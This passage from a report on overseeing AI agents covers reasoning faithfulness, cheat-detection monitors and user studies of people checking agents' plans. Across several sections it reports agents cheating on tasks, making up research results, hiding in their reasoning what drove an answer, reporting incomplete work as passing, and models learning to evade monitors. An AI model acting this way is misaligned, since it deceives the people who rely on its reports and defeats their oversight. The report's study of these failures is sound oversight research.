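This case should be interpreted cautiously. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also influences how often a model cheats. Its agreement with OpenAI gave the company a right to review and approve the post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Serious misbehaviour also appears to be much rarer in ordinary use. Transformer reports that OpenAI found Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees. At that rate, a company that runs an agent hundreds of times a week would still encounter such behaviour fairly often. One of OpenAI's examples is making up research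 results, which a planner could easily miss.

### What reasoning text leaves out

A log can settle whether an agent ran the solver, but it doesn't record why the language model chose one edit over another. Reasoning text looks as if it does. (With many current models, users see only a summary of it.)

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning often didn't mention the hint. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often, but current models from several companies still don't reliably mention the hints they follow.

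The same thing could happen with the truck shortage. Suppose the planner adds that she expects the cost to stay near 160. The agent caps the correct route and gets 184, then caps the route to customer 1 instead, gets 162 and keeps that version. In its reasoning text, it writes only that the request seems to concern customer 1. The developer would think the agent had simply misread the request, and might spend a day improving how the prompt describes customers. Seeing the 184 in the list of solver runs would point the developer to the real cause, which is that the agent chose the route that gave the cost the planner expected.

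*Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on whether reasoning text is faithful to a model's actual reasoning, describes an earlier test in which researchers cut the text short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. For the truck shortage, a developer could replace "customer 2" with "customer 1" in the reasoning and let the language model continue. If it still caps the route to customer 2, the altered sentence probably didn't determine the edit.

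The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can detect problems from the text. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits an important factor. Monitorability varies sharply between model families, so a company that switches to a different language model may find the new one's reasoning text much less informative.

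### Finding faults in reasoning text

Incomplete reasoning text can still help someone find faults. In 2025, METR built a classifier that searched o3's reasoning for signs of cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. People reviewed the highest-scoring cases and confirmed that the reasoning described the cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

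More recent evidence is mixed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that monitoring is likely to work for hard tasks, because the most advanced models still had to reason in words to complete them. AI companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases, although they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

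An agent can also disclose more during a run than in its final report. In the module experiment, the misleading file ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of the risk in 46 of these trials, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. *DecepEval* (2026), a set of tests for deception in agents, includes a plainer example, in which an agent writes that its implementation is incomplete and that the visible tests don't cover the relevant case, then reports to the user that all tests are passing. The statement about the tests is true, but the user would conclude that the work is finished. The benchmark labels this example "induced", so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

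An optimisation tool could automatically search for remarks such as "I'll assume the other caps follow the same pattern", then flag the run and count the solver calls. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence of what happened in the run, because the agent may have made an assumption without stating it.

Reasoning text is especially useful for misread requests, where the trace contains a valid edit and a successful solver run. In the case of the cap on the wrong route, if the reasoning contains "customer 2, so index 1" and the model's tables count from one, the developer has a likely explanation and can test it by correcting the index. If the reasoning shows that the agent chose between two meanings of "exclusive use of a roastery", the software can let the planner choose before the solver runs.

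Developers who train their own optimisation agents could accidentally destroy this source of information. METR warns that if training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, or to omit reasoning that would reveal the cheating. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring and then closing them. For OptiRepair, that would mean checking changed costs more strictly and not penalising the agent for writing that a cost looks convenient to change.

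### What to label as record and what as explanation

A tool should label something as a record only if software outside the agent's control produced it. For the truck shortage, the screen could be divided like this:

| Item | Label | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The cap on plant 2 to customer 2 goes from none to 5 | Record | A comparison of the models that the solver received before and after the edit |
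| Status, cost, optimality gap and shipments | Record | The solver's output, copied without passing through the language model |
| Number of solver runs, including failed ones | Record | The software that carries out tool calls |
| "You want to limit one route this week" | Explanation | The agent, until the planner confirms it |
| "The cost rises because plant 1 is more expensive for customer 2" | Explanation | The agent, with links to the runs it compared |
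| "I checked every cap from 0 to 10" | Explanation | The agent, next to the number of runs in the log |

The agent's reasoning text counts as explanation, even if the company stores it with everything else. Storing it preserves the agent's exact words, which an auditor may need, but they may still misdescribe what the agent did or why. The same applies to a summary written by a second language model.

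Records are also limited evidence of what an agent did. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues' test, a file counted as covered once the agent had read one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. A log entry for a solver run is similarly weak evidence that the agent used the result. But software can check the simpler claims. For the eleven caps, it could print "3 of 11 runs found" beside the agent's sentence and mark the eight costs with no recorded run.

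## What people do when they can see an agent's steps

A note such as "3 of 11 runs found" helps only if the planner reads it and knows what to do about it. In experiments, people are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over it, but they often miss errors in steps that look reasonable.

### A spreadsheet for 133 schools

The ten-school problem that Drossman and colleagues gave to simulated users is a simplified version of a real one. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin (2025) describe the tool that San Francisco used to change the start times of all 133 of its public schools in 2021.

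Boston had already tried something similar. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, its school committee unanimously approved an optimised schedule, but the district shelved it two weeks later after parents and city councillors protested. Drossman and colleagues write that the attempt failed because the people affected felt excluded.

In San Francisco, the researchers looked for schedules that were good enough rather than optimal. They replaced exact bus routes with a rough estimate of transport costs, which cut the time to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. District officials ticked constraints in a spreadsheet and got back the best schedules that satisfied them, so they could test ideas without waiting for the researchers. The new start times save over $5 million a year in transport. A year later, a majority of the nearly 28,000 elementary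 school parents and staff who answered a survey approved of the change, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

This is good evidence that officials will use an optimisation model they can steer themselves. It is weaker evidence of trust in the tool, because the families were judging the schedule and most of them had presumably never seen the spreadsheet. San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A new state law required later start times, and the schools were teaching online while the district planned the change.

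The published results don't cover whether officials would notice a wrong constraint. Experts had programmed the tick boxes, so officials had little reason to doubt that each box worked as labelled.

### People prefer a forecast they can adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. They asked 288 participants to predict how 20 students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Most participants had to choose between their own predictions and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

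In a second experiment, with 816 people, participants chose the model more often when they could adjust its predictions, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. Among those who couldn't change the predictions, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move them by 5 or 10 percentiles and 68% of those who could move them by 2. People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of them relied on the model, which was better at the task than they were.

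These participants weren't looking for a fault in the model, and an adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to correct a model that is off by 17.5. Their willingness to use the model is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have fixed it. If an agent caps the wrong route at 5 units and lets the planner adjust the number, she may feel more comfortable with the plan after changing the 5 to a 6, but the cap is still on the wrong route.

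### Editing plans and approving actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines what happens when people can correct an agent's intermediate steps. Its analysis covers 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5 on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as calling the function that sets an alarm. The original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

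The researchers split the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could check each action before the assistant carried it out, and approve it, comment on it or specify a different one. A third group could do both, and the last could do neither. For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers called a participant's trust calibrated if the participant trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one.

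| What participants could do | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct result, all tasks | Currency (flawed plan) | Alarms (correct plan) | Japan trip (correct plan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| Check actions | 50% | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 50% | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| Both | 50% | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Letting people edit the plan did not make them better at judging it. All four groups were right about half the time, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans without reading them. Many participants came close to doing that. In the two groups that couldn't edit, at least 81% trusted each correct plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each flawed one.

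Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could check actions intervened at least once. But their changes often missed the fault, and some introduced a new one.

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The original plan puts both transactions in one step, but each step becomes one action, so the assistant carries out only one transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, and a button let participants split a step in two, yet only about one in ten of those who could edit the plan got the right result.

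The alarm plan was correct from the start, but when the assistant carried it out on its own, the success rate fell from 95% without editing to 75% with it. When He et al. excluded the plans that participants had made worse, the rate rose back to 94%, so those edits account for nearly all of the drop.

Checking actions was more useful on the Japan trip, where the assistant often followed a correct plan but chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from 6% to 23% when participants checked the actions. Of 717 runs that started from a high-quality plan, 235 still went wrong, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action.

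People who could both edit and check took longer, and the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the expected 30. They also reported a higher mental load and less confidence. Their overall success rate was 56%, not significantly better than the 54% rate among people who could do neither.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group had to judge the plan, so there is no measure of how much people would have trusted the assistant without seeing one.

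The results also may not carry over directly to a company's planners. The participants earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, whereas a planner who has to explain a missed delivery has more reason to read carefully. GPT-3.5 was already an old model in 2025, and current models probably write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot.

### Technical users also miss silent errors

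In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in others, and in the rest contained a defect that the checks missed, much like a silent formulation error in an optimisation model.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misinterpreted it.

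The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they accept work unread when they are in a hurry or the task seems unimportant, and one said they don't look at much of what an agent does "unless it is not working". *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers, who also described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review.

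Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of every action and regular screenshots. Each participant ran three jobs at once, as many people would in practice. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical problem, 16 ended with a wrong result.

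The job with the most failures, which resembles a small planning problem, was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. The agent got it wrong in ten of 12 attempts. In a simpler job, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the agent's log that three items were in the basket and believed it, but the browser showed only two. This is another reason to take records from the software that did the work, as with solver runs.

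Specialists' checks can also be patchy. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who caught which errors in three experiments that a person and a team of AI agents ran together. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. Other agents were also checking the work, so these figures don't show how many errors the person would have found alone.

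The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Similarly, a planner is unlikely to find a wrong index in the code but will probably notice when a hospital is due to receive nothing.

### Rewinding a run to find the fault

A developer usually starts from a known failure and has to find its cause. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for debugging agents that work together by exchanging messages. It saves the state of every agent before each message. When the developer rewrites an earlier message, AGDebugger restores the saved states and lets the agents continue from that point in a new branch. The original run remains available for comparison.

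This would help with a chain of errors in the two-plant example. Suppose the agent misreads the truck shortage as a limit on everything plant 2 ships. The solver returns "infeasible", and the agent cuts customers' orders until it gets a solution. The developer rewinds to the message with the first edit and replaces that edit with the correct cap of 5 on the route to customer 2. If the new run ends at a cost of 184 with all orders intact, the misreading probably caused the cuts. If the agent cuts the orders anyway, there is a second fault. Language models can reply differently to the same prompt, so she should repeat the run a few times.

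Rewinding works only if the software restores the optimisation model as well as the messages. Otherwise, an agent that alters a solver object in a live session, as OptiCycle does, would continue from a model that already contains the cut orders. AGDebugger restores state only approximately because nobody can fully rewind a web page. Optimisation software can do better by saving a copy of the model before each edit.

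Two small user studies tested AGDebugger. In one, six people with computer science backgrounds looked for errors in two failed runs, with 15 minutes for each. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 minutes before trying any edits, and they identified the errors no better than with a plain log. In the other, eight people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded. Participants still rated the ability to reset a run 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand why the agents had failed. AGDebugger therefore seems more useful for testing an explanation of a failure than for finding one.

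Automated methods also struggled to find the cause of failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the agent responsible and the step where the error occurred. The best automated method identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

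Newer language models may do considerably better. The 14.2% figure is more relevant to many optimisation agents, because a single language model often does all the work, so the developer already knows which agent to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against blaming the last visible error. In the two-plant example, the last visible error is the cut in customers' orders, and simply forbidding such cuts would not correct the misreading.

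### The case against showing the steps

These studies support a serious objection to making an agent's steps visible. Reading them takes time that the agent was supposed to save, so people skim. When they do read, a sensible-looking process can persuade them that a wrong answer is right. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising a finished run, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the "reasonable" steps. The researchers conclude that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

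Optimisation could make this worse. Most people missed the fault in the currency plan even though it was written in everyday language. A planner without mathematical training might have to judge whether a constraint should contain "≤ 1" or "= 1". If her manager believes this review protects the company, he may drop other checks that would have worked better. She may also damage a correct model, as participants did with the alarm plan. On this view, the company should restrict what the agent can change, test the result automatically and show the planner only the shipments.

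The objection is most convincing when traces are long or the reader doesn't understand the mathematics. It applies less clearly to a single line such as "plant 2 to customer 2: at most 5 units". Participants in these experiments checked multi-step plans, browsing sessions or code, which take much more effort to compare with a request. ReOpt-LLM's patches are far shorter, but Ye and colleagues tested them without users, so the advantage for planners is still a reasonable guess.

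### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used their results to design a new interface, which lists the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent made. Twelve people tried it and found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster than with the original display, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the original display.

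With so few people, these estimates are rough. For the truck shortage, such an interface could show the requested limit next to the edit, along with the assumption that the shortage lasts one week. This would probably save the planner time, but the company shouldn't rely on it to catch more mistakes.

Approval requests can help when the person has something concrete to compare them with, as with the itineraries for Japan, but they can't reveal a missing step. In the currency task, nobody who could check actions but not edit the plan got the right result, because the assistant never proposed the second transaction. An optimisation agent that asks for approval before changing a hard constraint, such as a customer's order, would let the planner stop the cut in customer 2's demand. But if the agent omitted a constraint she had asked for, no approval request would appear, so she would also need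 a list of everything she asked for, with the edit that implements each item.

The timing of approvals has a limited effect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. The alarm result also suggests that a planner should be able to reject an edit or restate her request without rewriting the constraint herself.

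Comparing plans helps people make decisions. San Francisco's officials could see how each choice affected transport costs and existing routines, and they settled on a schedule that the district then adopted. Neither He and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether comparing plans also helps people find errors, and the San Francisco case doesn't show that it does.

The form of the comparison probably matters. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes scientists who needed familiar views of their data to judge an agent's intermediate results. One had to clarify the request and have the agent's script changed before being able to check a single step. A planner's familiar view is likely to be a delivery schedule, so the software should produce one automatically.

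Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were good at noticing failures that the software made visible, which suggests a different use for automatic checks. If a check finds that customer 2 ordered 15 units but will receive only 5, it can stop the run and display both numbers. Explaining that discrepancy is much easier for the planner than finding it in a trace that looks fine.
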